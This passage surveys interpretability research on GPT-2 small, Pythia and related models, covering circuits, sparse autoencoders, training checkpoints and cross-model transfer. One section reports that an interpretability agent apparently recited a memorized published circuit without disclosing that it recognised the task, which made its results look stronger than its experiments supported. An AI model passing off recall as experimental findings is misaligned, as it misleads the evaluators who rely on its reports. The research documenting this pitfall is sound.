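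A search for missing parts added 63 combinations of an attention head and a word position to the circuit. On a fresh set of 26,000 sentences, where the full model made 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the errors, up from 14.2 percent for the original circuit. Its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Adding random combinations instead reproduced at most 41 percent of the errors, so the improvement depends on which parts the search chose. The 63 additions also make the circuit much less compact.

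Zhang and colleagues then studied the 137 errors that the extension had newly reproduced. They replaced what the added heads had read from the object's position with what those heads would have read if the object were "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 cases. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-Inhibition Heads' output at its earlier value, 68 of the corrections disappeared. So the object being handed over affects how these heads process the repeated name, and sometimes the Name Movers copy "John" as a result. A second route begins in the first layer, where five heads alter the model's record of the right name. The Name Movers then retrieve it less and the negative heads retrieve it more. This route alone could reproduce 35 of the errors.

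### The same task in retrained models

To learn which parts of a frozen model's circuit are accidents of training, researchers need to compare it with other models. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ from one another only in the random starting point of their training. All six prefer the right name at least 98.9 percent of the time.

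The researchers took pairs of sentences with different right answers and copied the output of a few heads at the last word from one sentence into the other. If the model switched to the other sentence's answer in more than 90 percent of pairs, they counted those heads as sufficient. GPT-2 small needs three heads, since no single head or pair among its 144 is sufficient. In each of the five other models, exactly one pair is enough. The count of 26 is consistent with this because it covers every step from noticing the repetition onward, while three heads are enough to deliver the answer at the end. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small differently from the other models, so the difference between them may not be due to chance alone.

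*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports another difference, this time between GPT-2 small and five larger models. The researchers looked for the smallest set of directions in a model's internal activity that carries the task. In GPT-2 small, removing the directions only at the second "John" lowered performance to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. In the other models, performance fell that far only when the researchers also removed the directions at the end of the sentence.

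He and colleagues also measured how often a routine estimate gets such counts wrong. They tested false claims that a set of heads passes the threshold, using sets that fall half a percentage point short. An estimate from 100 sentence pairs accepted these claims 38 percent of the time, and one from 2,000 pairs still accepted 16 percent. Their alternative, which keeps drawing new pairs until the evidence is strong enough, accepted none in 3,600 trials.

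### New facts and new methods

ACDC and the study by Miller and colleagues contributed mostly to method. Both used this circuit because it was the best described one available, and any other circuit mapped as carefully would have served. The sparse-feature audit contributed one fact about wording and a warning about how to read features. The study by He and colleagues compared several models but focused mainly on the resources such comparisons require. The findings that changed the picture of GPT-2 small itself came from the papers on copy suppression, counterweights and errors, and from the part of Nainani and colleagues' work showing that the model uses the same heads on harder sentences.

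The error study is the most informative about diminishing returns. Zhang and colleagues relied largely on techniques that the 2022 paper had already used, including path patching, whereas progress on InceptionV1 resumed when researchers brought a new tool to it. They applied these techniques to sentences that most earlier work had studied only as part of an average. Someone could have done much of this in 2023. The explanation of the circuit had looked nearly complete because the usual score gave so little weight to what was missing. However, the new findings concern fewer than one sentence in a hundred, and the original paper explained much of how the model handles the rest.

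### A circuit that AI systems know by heart

By 2026 researchers were using the circuit largely to test new tools. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) tests its method on the same kind of sentence. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls the task the most replicated in circuit discovery and checks six algorithms partly by how many of the published heads they find. This check assumes that the published list is right, so an algorithm could score worse for finding the parts missing from the 2022 circuit.

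AI research agents make this problem more serious, because the answer may be in their training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the heads of six published circuits without telling it their roles. For each head, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its ideas, averaging about 14 tool calls. A second model, GPT-5, compared its conclusions with those of the human researchers, and the agent seemed competitive.

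But when the researchers asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number, with their roles, without running any experiments. Its lists of the three main Name Movers and the four S-Inhibition Heads match the 2022 paper exactly. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. None of this was obvious from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and still got some heads wrong.

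Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. Its accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70 percent, then dropped sharply. An agent working purely from memory would not have been affected, so this one did use the experimental results. Its stable accuracy at lower levels of scrambling is harder to interpret, since it may have remembered the answer or still been able to detect the pattern despite the noise.

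They proposed swapping the weights of two heads that supposedly do the same job and seeing whether the model's behavior changes, a check that needs no published answer. Researchers could also test agents on retrained models like the five that He and colleagues examined. These models do the same task, but head numbers memorized from the 2022 paper would almost certainly be wrong for them. An agent could still guess, without running experiments, that some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one.

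## What else GPT-2 small has yielded, and how much of it is explained

The John and Mary circuit explains one kind of sentence. Researchers have found other things in the same weights since 2019, starting with a way to read the model's predictions before it has finished making them. The model's running record for each word has 768 numbers, and every layer adds to it. A final step multiplies the finished record by a matrix to get a score for every word in the vocabulary. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied this step to the record after earlier layers, which gives the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Several of the studies below use this technique, called the logit lens.

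The model tracks word order by adding a learned vector to each word for its position in the text, up to position 1,024. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) credits Yedidia with discovering in 2023 that these vectors form a helix. In a plot of the vectors' entries, some rise or fall steadily with position, while others swing up and down about twice over the whole range, peaking at different positions. This roughly explains the shape, since a steady climb combined with a circular motion gives a helix.

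### Choosing a year after 1732

GPT-2 small usually completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, generated 10,000 such sentences and scored the model by the probability it gave to valid years minus the probability it gave to invalid ones:

*score* = Σ *p*(*y*) for *y* > *YY* − Σ *p*(*y*) for *y* ≤ *YY*

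Here *YY* is the last two digits of the starting year. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the model averaged 0.817.

The researchers used path patching, as in the John and Mary study, to find the parts responsible. They made a second version of each sentence in which the starting year ended in 01. Nearly every end year is valid when the starting year is 1701, so a part that receives this version stops favoring years after 1732 in particular. If the part matters, the score drops.

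The circuit they found has seven attention heads, in the sixth to tenth layers, and the MLPs of the last four layers. The heads attend to the starting year and copy it to the end of the sentence. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the heads' output, the top word was the starting year. The MLPs in the tenth and eleventh layers then raise the scores of all later years. The last MLP mainly raises the scores of the first 50 or so years after the start, which makes implausibly long wars less likely. The ninth-layer MLP affects the output mostly through the other three MLPs.

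When everything outside the circuit received the 01 sentences, the score was 0.727, about 89 percent of the original. When the circuit received them and the rest of the model received the normal sentences, the score fell to −0.366.

Hanna and colleagues then looked inside the eleventh-layer MLP, which has 3,072 neurons. A single neuron can't compare two years, because the cutoff has to move with the starting year and the neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the possible answers. But the summed contributions of the ten most important neurons produced a rough cutoff in about the right place.

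This does not explain why each neuron responds to some starting years more than to others. The model represents the years in order along a curve. Removing the dimensions that contain this curve made little difference, although the curve had looked like a promising basis for comparing years. The researchers could not tell whether the MLPs do something like a comparison or have memorized which years follow which.

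The circuit also works on prices, as in "ranges from $1732 to $17". But it can activate when it shouldn't. Given a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model uses it and predicts a year after 1732.

The interpretability company Goodfire later returned to the task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using a cross-layer transcoder, a second network related to the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate the MLPs. It represents the input to each MLP with a small number of active features, then uses them to predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Goodfire's version had 589,824 features, of which about 79 were active at a time.

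The researchers traced the features that mattered for a prompt about a war starting in 1711. Some promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, while another acted only when the year ended in 11. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years, and in ordinary text it responded to the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. They described the picture as less clean than the 2023 one.

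The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, which fits the memorization hypothesis. But training a transcoder to use few features at once may favor narrow ones, and Goodfire selected features from a single sentence. The new tool revealed more detail, but it is still unclear how the MLPs compare years.

### One attention head on ordinary text

Both circuits describe what parts of the model do on test sentences that researchers wrote. *Copy Suppression* measured how much of one head's effect it could explain on ordinary web text. This is the head from the John and Mary circuit that lowers the score of words the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which helps the model predict "war".

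To test this account, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They let it attend only to the 5 percent of earlier words that the model most expected to come next, and only lower the scores of those words. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones:

*share explained* = 1 − *D*(copy suppression only) / *D*(head ablated)

*D* is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions have moved. Restricting both where the head attends and what it writes left 76.9 percent of its effect. Restricting only where it attends left 95.2 percent, while restricting only what it writes left 81.1 percent, so most of the unexplained part lies in what it writes. The account also does not cover exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

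### The days of the week in a circle

In 2024, Bloom released sparse autoencoders for every layer of the model. Each feature in an autoencoder is a single direction, but Engels and colleagues suspected that the model also represents some things in two or more dimensions.

They first had to define what would count as a single two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude would not qualify, because they can vary independently and are better described as two features. Nor would a set of dog breeds, because only one breed is active at a time. For each candidate, the researchers therefore calculated the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other, however the axes are rotated, and the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band across the plane. A circle does well on both measures because its coordinates always constrain each other and no narrow band contains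 most of its points.

As with the curves in InceptionV1, an autoencoder tends to split a circle into many features that point to different places around it. Engels and colleagues reversed this by grouping features with similar directions into 1,000 clusters, then rebuilt the model's activity from one cluster at a time. In layer 7, they found separate circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. The clusters that produced them ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the combined measure.

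A circle would be convenient for calculating what day comes four days after Friday. But GPT-2 small got only 8 of 49 such questions right, when picking a day at random would get about 7. Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether models use the circle on two larger ones, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which got 31 and 29 right. They assigned each day *α*, numbered from 0 to 6, a point on a circle:

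*circle*(*α*) = [cos(2π*α*/7), sin(2π*α*/7)]

They then found the plane in the model's activity that best matched these points, moved the activity in that plane from one day's point to another's, and replaced the rest of the activity at that word with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activity. The larger models therefore use their circles for this task, but nobody has shown what the circle in GPT-2 small is for.

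It is also unclear whether the days form a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's representation toward Tuesday, as if the space between the days represented time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times shifted Llama's representation by at most 6 degrees, though neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. When they moved the representation along the circle, the model's prediction of a train's departure time hardly changed. They concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. They also studied Mistral and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, but not GPT-2 small. If the result holds there, the days differ from the curves in InceptionV1, where every angle in between has a meaning.

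### The pace of discovery

The table also includes a survey of all the attention heads, published in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024).

| Year | Finding about GPT-2 small | Method | Main number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Readable predictions in intermediate layers | Logit lens | None |
| 2023 | Helix in the position vectors | Inspecting the vectors | 1,024 positions |
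| 2023 | Greater-than circuit | Path patching | 89% of the score |
| 2023 | Copy-suppression head | Reading weights, ablation | 76.9% of the head's effect |
| 2024 | Features in every layer | Sparse autoencoders | 12 layers |
| 2024 | Most heads have several roles | Sparse autoencoders | At least 90% of 144 heads |
| 2024 | Circles for days, months and years | Clustering autoencoder features | 3 circles in 1,000 clusters |
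| 2025 or later | Number features in the greater-than task | Cross-layer transcoder | 589,824 features |

Six of the eight date from 2023 and 2024. This doesn't show that the model was running out of things to find, because the list leaves out the John and Mary work, which was still producing new facts in 2026. Researchers may have spent less time looking for new behaviors in the model.

### How much of the model these findings explain

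One researcher tried to work through the whole model by hand, using only the weights and starting with the first attention layer, which is the easiest because the model has not yet combined information from different words. The positions of words take up about 55 of the 768 entries in the record, almost separately from the words themselves. Of the layer's 12 heads, four seem to attend to the rest of a word that the model has received in pieces, and three attend to earlier copies of the same word. Three or four attend to words that clarify the context, so that "Aber" can be read as the start of either a clothing brand or a Harry Potter character's name. The remaining head may attend to other examples of the same category, such as another place name.

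This picture is surprisingly orderly, but it covers only the attention half of one of the model's 12 layers. It also treats a normalization step as linear, which made the calculated attention scores noticeably wrong in at least one example. Later layers are harder to explain because their inputs already mix information from many words.

Kissane and colleagues covered all 144 heads but in less depth. They trained an autoencoder on each attention layer and inspected the ten features that each head contributed to most. They judged that at least 90 percent of heads have several unrelated roles, so a label such as "Name Mover Head" probably describes only part of what a head does. The survey also helped explain why the model has several induction heads that seem to do the same job. Some respond mainly to long repeated stretches of text, and others to short ones.

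Autoencoders leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and one way to measure this is to replace a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The score is 100 percent if the model then predicts text as well as before, and 0 if it does as badly as when the layer outputs zeros. Kissane and colleagues got scores from 76 to 99 percent for the 12 attention layers. Setting a whole layer to zero is very damaging, so even an imperfect reconstruction can score high. They replaced only one layer at a time, and errors can build up when several are replaced together. Goodfire's transcoder, which can replace the MLPs of every layer, had a token accuracy of only 59 percent.

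A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that people understand the features. Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 random features from each layer and could interpret about 80 percent. These interpretations describe what the features respond to but explain much less about how the model computes them.

Researchers have no single figure for how much of GPT-2 small they have explained. They have a quantitative account of about three quarters of one head's effect on ordinary text, fairly good circuits for a few narrow tasks, and rough labels for many other parts. Together, these do not explain how the model writes an ordinary English paragraph. A convincing explanation might let someone write a program by hand that produced similar text. Nobody has come close to this for GPT-2 small, though Olah and Cammarata did write a version of InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand.

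### Training a more readable model

Another approach is to build a model that is easier to explain in the first place. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI that resemble GPT-2 but have very few connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

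The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes (individual neurons and channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model produces. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

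In another circuit, the model determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The readable model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability that had not been made readable.

The researchers spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, but they had chosen these circuits because they looked simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

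Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to measure how large those parts are. They set one weight at a time to zero and noted where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

*recovery* = 1 − (*L*(restored by rule) − *L*(original)) / (*L*(weight removed) − *L*(original))

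*L* is the model's average prediction error. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of its effect, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent, and the rule applied to no more than half the text. The test was repeated on text that the language model had not seen when it wrote the rule.

In one of OpenAI's sparse models, 15 percent of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that reliably predicted when the weight matters. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, only 0.4 percent did. GPT-2 small is also an ordinary model, so its share would probably be low too. A low share doesn't mean that a model has no understandable structure, because ordinary models spread their computation over many weights that each have little effect. Even in the sparse model, most of the sampled weights had no reliable rule, and the rules predict only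 when a weight matters.

Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, according to Gao and colleagues, who had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubted that such models would ever match the best ordinary ones. As a possible workaround, they trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activity to and from that of an existing ordinary model, but the results were preliminary.

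### Splitting up the weights of an ordinary model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) looked for a better way to divide an ordinary model into parts. Their model has 67 million weights, about half as many as GPT-2 small, and four layers, a third as many. They expressed each weight matrix as a sum of many simple matrices, and the model should need only a few of them for any given input.

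A second network estimates which pieces each input needs. If a piece is unnecessary, removing it should not change the output, whatever other unnecessary pieces are also missing. The researchers tested this by removing random combinations and combinations an algorithm chose to do as much damage as possible. The second test guards against pairs of pieces that cancel each other out, which might look unnecessary if the researchers only removed them together.

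The method found pieces that span several attention heads, which may help with heads that have many roles. Braun and colleagues reported that it gave a better tradeoff between accuracy and the number of active pieces than transcoders did, and that its results were about as interpretable. They also used what they had learned to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

Unlike sparse training, this method can in principle work on an existing model. Other researchers had applied an earlier version to one layer of GPT-2 small. If the newer version works on the whole model, it could make GPT-2 small productive to study again, as autoencoders did for InceptionV1.

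### Why researchers still use GPT-2 small in 2026

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) compares GPT-2 small to the guinea pigs and white mice of biology. Wang and Ma chose the model because it is open, has a typical design and is small enough for its weaknesses to show. They thought a larger model might overcome difficulties by memorizing more. They tested whether GPT-2 small learns English more easily than artificial languages, such as English with every sentence reversed. In their larger experiment, the final error on reversed sentences was 1.26 times as high as on normal ones, though they trained only one model in each condition.

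Wang and Ma trained new copies of GPT-2 small from scratch instead of studying OpenAI's weights, so their GPT-2 small is more like a laboratory strain of mice than a single mouse. Their results are evidence about the design but add nothing to the list of findings about the released model.

People often use the released weights because others have already mapped parts of them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuit-finding methods partly on GPT-2 small's published circuits for the John and Mary task, the greater-than task and acronym completion. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) also runs its main GPT-2 experiments on the small model, and it tests models with about 7 billion weights as well. Repeated experiments on GPT-2 small also take little compute because of its size.

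## Pythia and other model families with saved checkpoints

OpenAI released only the finished weights of GPT-2 small, so nobody can check when in training its John and Mary circuit formed, or how the model handled such sentences before then. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of language models together with their training histories. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The group trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates.

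Pythia includes 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each of its 16 models. The first is from before training began, the next ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and a full run covers about 300 billion.

### What Pythia holds constant

All Pythia models trained on the same version of the Pile were trained on the same text in the same order. A researcher can therefore look up exactly which passages a model had been trained on by step 20,000, and can rule out text order as the reason a small model and a large one behave differently. Most of the larger models were also trained with lower learning rates, so size is not quite the only difference between them.

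Pythia's saved weights never change, so the suite is as fixed a target as GPT-2 small. But it contains 2,464 networks instead of one, and researchers know how they are related. The earlier public families GPT-Neo and BLOOM had 30 and 8 checkpoints per model.

Others have since released model families in the same way. *OLMo* (2024) introduced models with 1 and 7 billion weights, more than 500 checkpoints, and tools for reproducing the order of the training text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced a second generation, and *Olmo 3* (2025) added models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Some of these write out their reasoning before they answer. Their developers released checkpoints from every stage of training.

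### Reading and rerunning a history

A finished model may do better on questions about things its training text mentions often, but its final weights don't show when that pattern began. Biderman and colleagues looked for the start of it in Pythia's saved checkpoints. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy began to track the frequency of the relevant terms only after step 65,000, 45 percent of the way through training. Smaller models mostly never showed the pattern.

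The Pythia researchers also repeated the last 7 or 21 percent of training with most of the pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones, and the resulting models showed less gender bias on a test. Each new run started from a checkpoint of the original run, so the changed pronouns are the likely cause. Biologists can similarly restart evolution from bacteria frozen at intervals during an experiment.

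Researchers can sometimes tell from a network's training history that a striking structure is left over from an earlier stage. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training, gives the example of neurons that respond to only one of a network's output classes. Work published in 2023 traced these neurons, which had once looked like a promising way to interpret networks, to an early phase of training.

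### Forecasting what a model will memorize

Language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including personal information. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, used Pythia to find out whether a developer could see this coming before paying for a full training run. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and compared its next 32 with the real ones:

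*score* = (1/32) Σ 1(*S*ᵢ = *G*ᵢ), for *i* from 33 to 64

*S* is the training text, *G* is the model's output, and each matching token counts as 1. A passage qualified as memorized only if all 32 tokens matched.

They then tried to predict which passages the finished 12-billion-weight model would memorize. One forecast used what smaller finished models had memorized, and the other used earlier checkpoints of the large model. Precision is the share of forecast passages that the finished model memorized. Recall is the share of its memorized passages that the forecast included, which matters more to a developer who wants to avoid leaks. The compute column is based on the usual rule that training compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens.

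| Basis of the forecast | Share of full training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 12B model after 23 million passages | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B model after 85 million passages | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B model after 126 million passages | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

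A checkpoint saved a sixth of the way through a large model's training predicts only half of the passages the finished model will memorize. By the time a checkpoint predicts nine in ten, the developer has spent most of the training budget. At equal cost, a fully trained smaller model predicts the large model's memorization better than a partly trained checkpoint does.

The result is mostly negative, though an earlier draft made it look better because an error in the analysis code inflated the recall figures. It is also unclear how well the result generalizes, because no other public model family at the time had the checkpoints and known data order needed to repeat the study. The only replication was on Pythia's own second set of models.

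### When abilities appear

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked four simple tasks through Pythia's training, including the John and Mary sentences and the greater-than task studied in GPT-2 small. Models of different sizes learned each task after training on about the same amount of text. The attention heads used for these tasks also formed at similar points in training. Name movers, which copy "Mary" into the output, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned to complete the sentences correctly.

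Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned the John and Mary task fastest, while the two largest learned it at about the same pace as the 160-million-weight model. Tigges and colleagues suspected a limit on how fast the necessary attention heads can form.

Four tasks in one model family provide limited evidence. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers 91 tasks, tested on models from Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360, another open project. Some tasks were simple, such as putting a word in capitals, while others combined two or more simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model, the researchers recorded when accuracy on each task first passed 80 percent, then compared the order of the tasks across models.

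Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their task orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. Combined tasks usually came no earlier than their parts, though 22 of 76 came earlier.

This is good evidence for a principle that holds across families, but the agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed 80 percent. They also sampled checkpoints only about every 20 billion tokens, so they couldn't determine the order of the abilities that Tigges and colleagues saw forming within the first 10 billion.

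### The same training from new random seeds

Training starts from random weights, so any one run may be unusual. To find out how much this matters, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated Pythia's training nine times at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Each repetition used a new random seed, which changed the starting weights and how the text was shuffled into batches. The 45 new runs added about 7,000 checkpoints and, with the originals, brought the total to ten runs per size.

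Average accuracy was very similar across seeds, but the answers to individual questions were not. The researchers measured agreement between two runs with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Kappa rose to about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same option about 62 percent of the time. So two models that differ only in their seed and score equally well on a benchmark can disagree on more than a third of its questions.

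Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden jumps in training error. Someone who had only one of those runs could not have known that it was atypical. Anyone who studies only OpenAI's GPT-2 small likewise cannot tell whether it is typical.

### The same algorithm carried by different heads

Tigges and colleagues also asked whether a circuit stays the same once it has formed. At each checkpoint of the models with up to 2.8 billion weights, they used a program to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

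The components of these circuits kept changing during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head helped the model continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" until near the end of training, when a head six layers later took over that role. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

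To see whether the method had changed along with the heads, the researchers worked out the John and Mary circuit in the finished 160-million-weight model. They found much the same steps as in GPT-2 small, from detecting the repeated name to copying the remaining one. They then measured how much of the relevant effect ran through each step at earlier checkpoints and in three larger models. The scores were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the last step, and they stayed stable after the circuit had formed.

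There were small differences. The 160-million-weight model lacks the heads that attend directly from the second "John" to the first, which the larger models have. As in GPT-2 medium, Pythia's copy-suppression heads push down "John" instead of the right answer.

The result supports the idea that studying one model can teach researchers about others, although a list of the specific attention heads involved may be out of date even for a later checkpoint of the same model. The test was also favorable to this idea. The scores measure how much a model uses steps the researchers already knew about, so an additional, unknown route could go unnoticed if it was not too large. The tasks were easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warned that harder ones might allow a greater variety of solutions.

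### How many neurons recur

If heads can trade roles within one run, individual neurons in separate runs might have little in common. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and looked for neurons in the other four that were active on the same words as a given neuron in the first. Some resemblance would turn up by luck among so many candidates, so they subtracted the best match to be found in a randomly rotated version of each layer:

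*excess*(*i*) = average over the other models of [max *r*(*i*, neuron) − max *r*(*i*, rotated neuron)]

Here *r* is the correlation between the activity of neuron *i* and that of a candidate. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admitted was arbitrary. Only 4.16 percent of neurons passed in GPT-2 small, 1.23 percent in GPT-2 medium, and 1.26 percent in Pythia's 160-million-weight model, which has the same number of layers as GPT-2 small. By this measure GPT-2 small, the most studied of the three, is an exception.

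The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another responds to medical text, and a third makes the model less likely to produce a year between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that such neurons appear early. More than 80 percent were still universal at later checkpoints, and removing universal neurons made the models' predictions noticeably worse.

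A researcher who catalogs neurons one by one in a single model therefore collects facts that mostly apply only to that model. The models could still share features, because superposition could spread the same feature over different combinations of neurons in each network. Comparing single neurons would miss such a feature.

### From GPT-2 and Pythia to Llama

In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu and colleagues studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small usually repeats "Google", but the two negative heads from the John and Mary circuit counteract this. Multiplying those heads' attention to the repeated word by five raised the share of true answers from 4 to 50 percent. The researchers chose GPT-2 small because earlier interpretability studies had used it most, and they confirmed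 their main findings on Pythia's 6.9-billion-weight model.

A year later, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They first had to repair the data, because GPT-2 small had learned the true answer to only about half of the 10,000 prompts. After this, the main findings held up in both models, and the two heads raised GPT-2 small's true answers from 5 to 46 percent.

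They then studied Llama 3.1 8B, a newer Meta model about the same size as the larger Pythia model. They found just one head that strongly favored the false answer, while support for the true one was spread over many heads. Switching off the head that favored the false answer, or boosting the two that most favored the true one, had only a mild effect, raising true answers from 15 to 22 percent.

Llama may divide this work among more heads. Dotsinski and colleagues suggested another explanation: the logit lens, which they used to find the heads, may work less well on Llama. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it shows that the method failed to carry over to Llama but doesn't establish whether the mechanism did.

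The original finding was also narrower than it had seemed, even in GPT-2 small. More than half of the prompts were about cars and computers, and many of those product names contain the answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". On most other topics, the false answer was still more likely than the true one after the researchers boosted the two heads. Rewording the prompt as a question, without changing any heads, brought the share of true answers to about 50 percent.

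### Carrying tools across 110 pairs of models

The most favorable evidence on transfer concerns directions in a model's activity, which are simpler than circuits. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, and tried tools built for one model on each of the others. One tool was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding it to the activity makes the model refuse harmless requests. Another tool picks out correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

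To carry a tool over, the researchers ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the activity of one to that of the other. They passed the tool through the map and compared its effect with that of a tool built for the second model directly:

*recovery* = (*E*(carried) − *E*(none)) / (*E*(native) − *E*(none))

*E* is the size of the effect, such as the share of harmless requests refused. How much survived depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map.

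| Tool | Map fitted on ordinary questions | With unlabeled task prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal steering | 54% | 102% |
| Correct answers, ARC science questions | 16% | 88% |
| Correct answers, TruthfulQA | 77% | 98% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough. Random directions recovered at most 1 percent of the refusal effect, so the carried direction did not work merely by disturbing the model. A direction from the smallest Llama model steered a 70-billion-weight one at 101 percent. A map can't carry over a distinction that is missing from its training prompts, and one fitted only on math problems carried over almost nothing. Armstrong and colleagues think gaps of this kind explain why some earlier attempts failed.

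The refusal result is evidence that the models share a mechanism, but it saves little work, because the same 32 prompts are enough to build a refusal direction in the second model from scratch, with 97 percent recovery. The saving for correct answers is modest. On the science questions, the tool carried over from the first model helped as much as about 25 labeled examples.

These results are compatible with the Llama failure. Dotsinski and colleagues looked for a few specialized heads, while Armstrong and colleagues used directions in the combined activity of a whole layer. Such directions can correspond between two models even if the models distribute computation across their heads differently. Armstrong and colleagues did not test circuits or sparse autoencoder features, which make up most of what researchers have learned about GPT-2 small.

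### No theory of when to expect the same circuit

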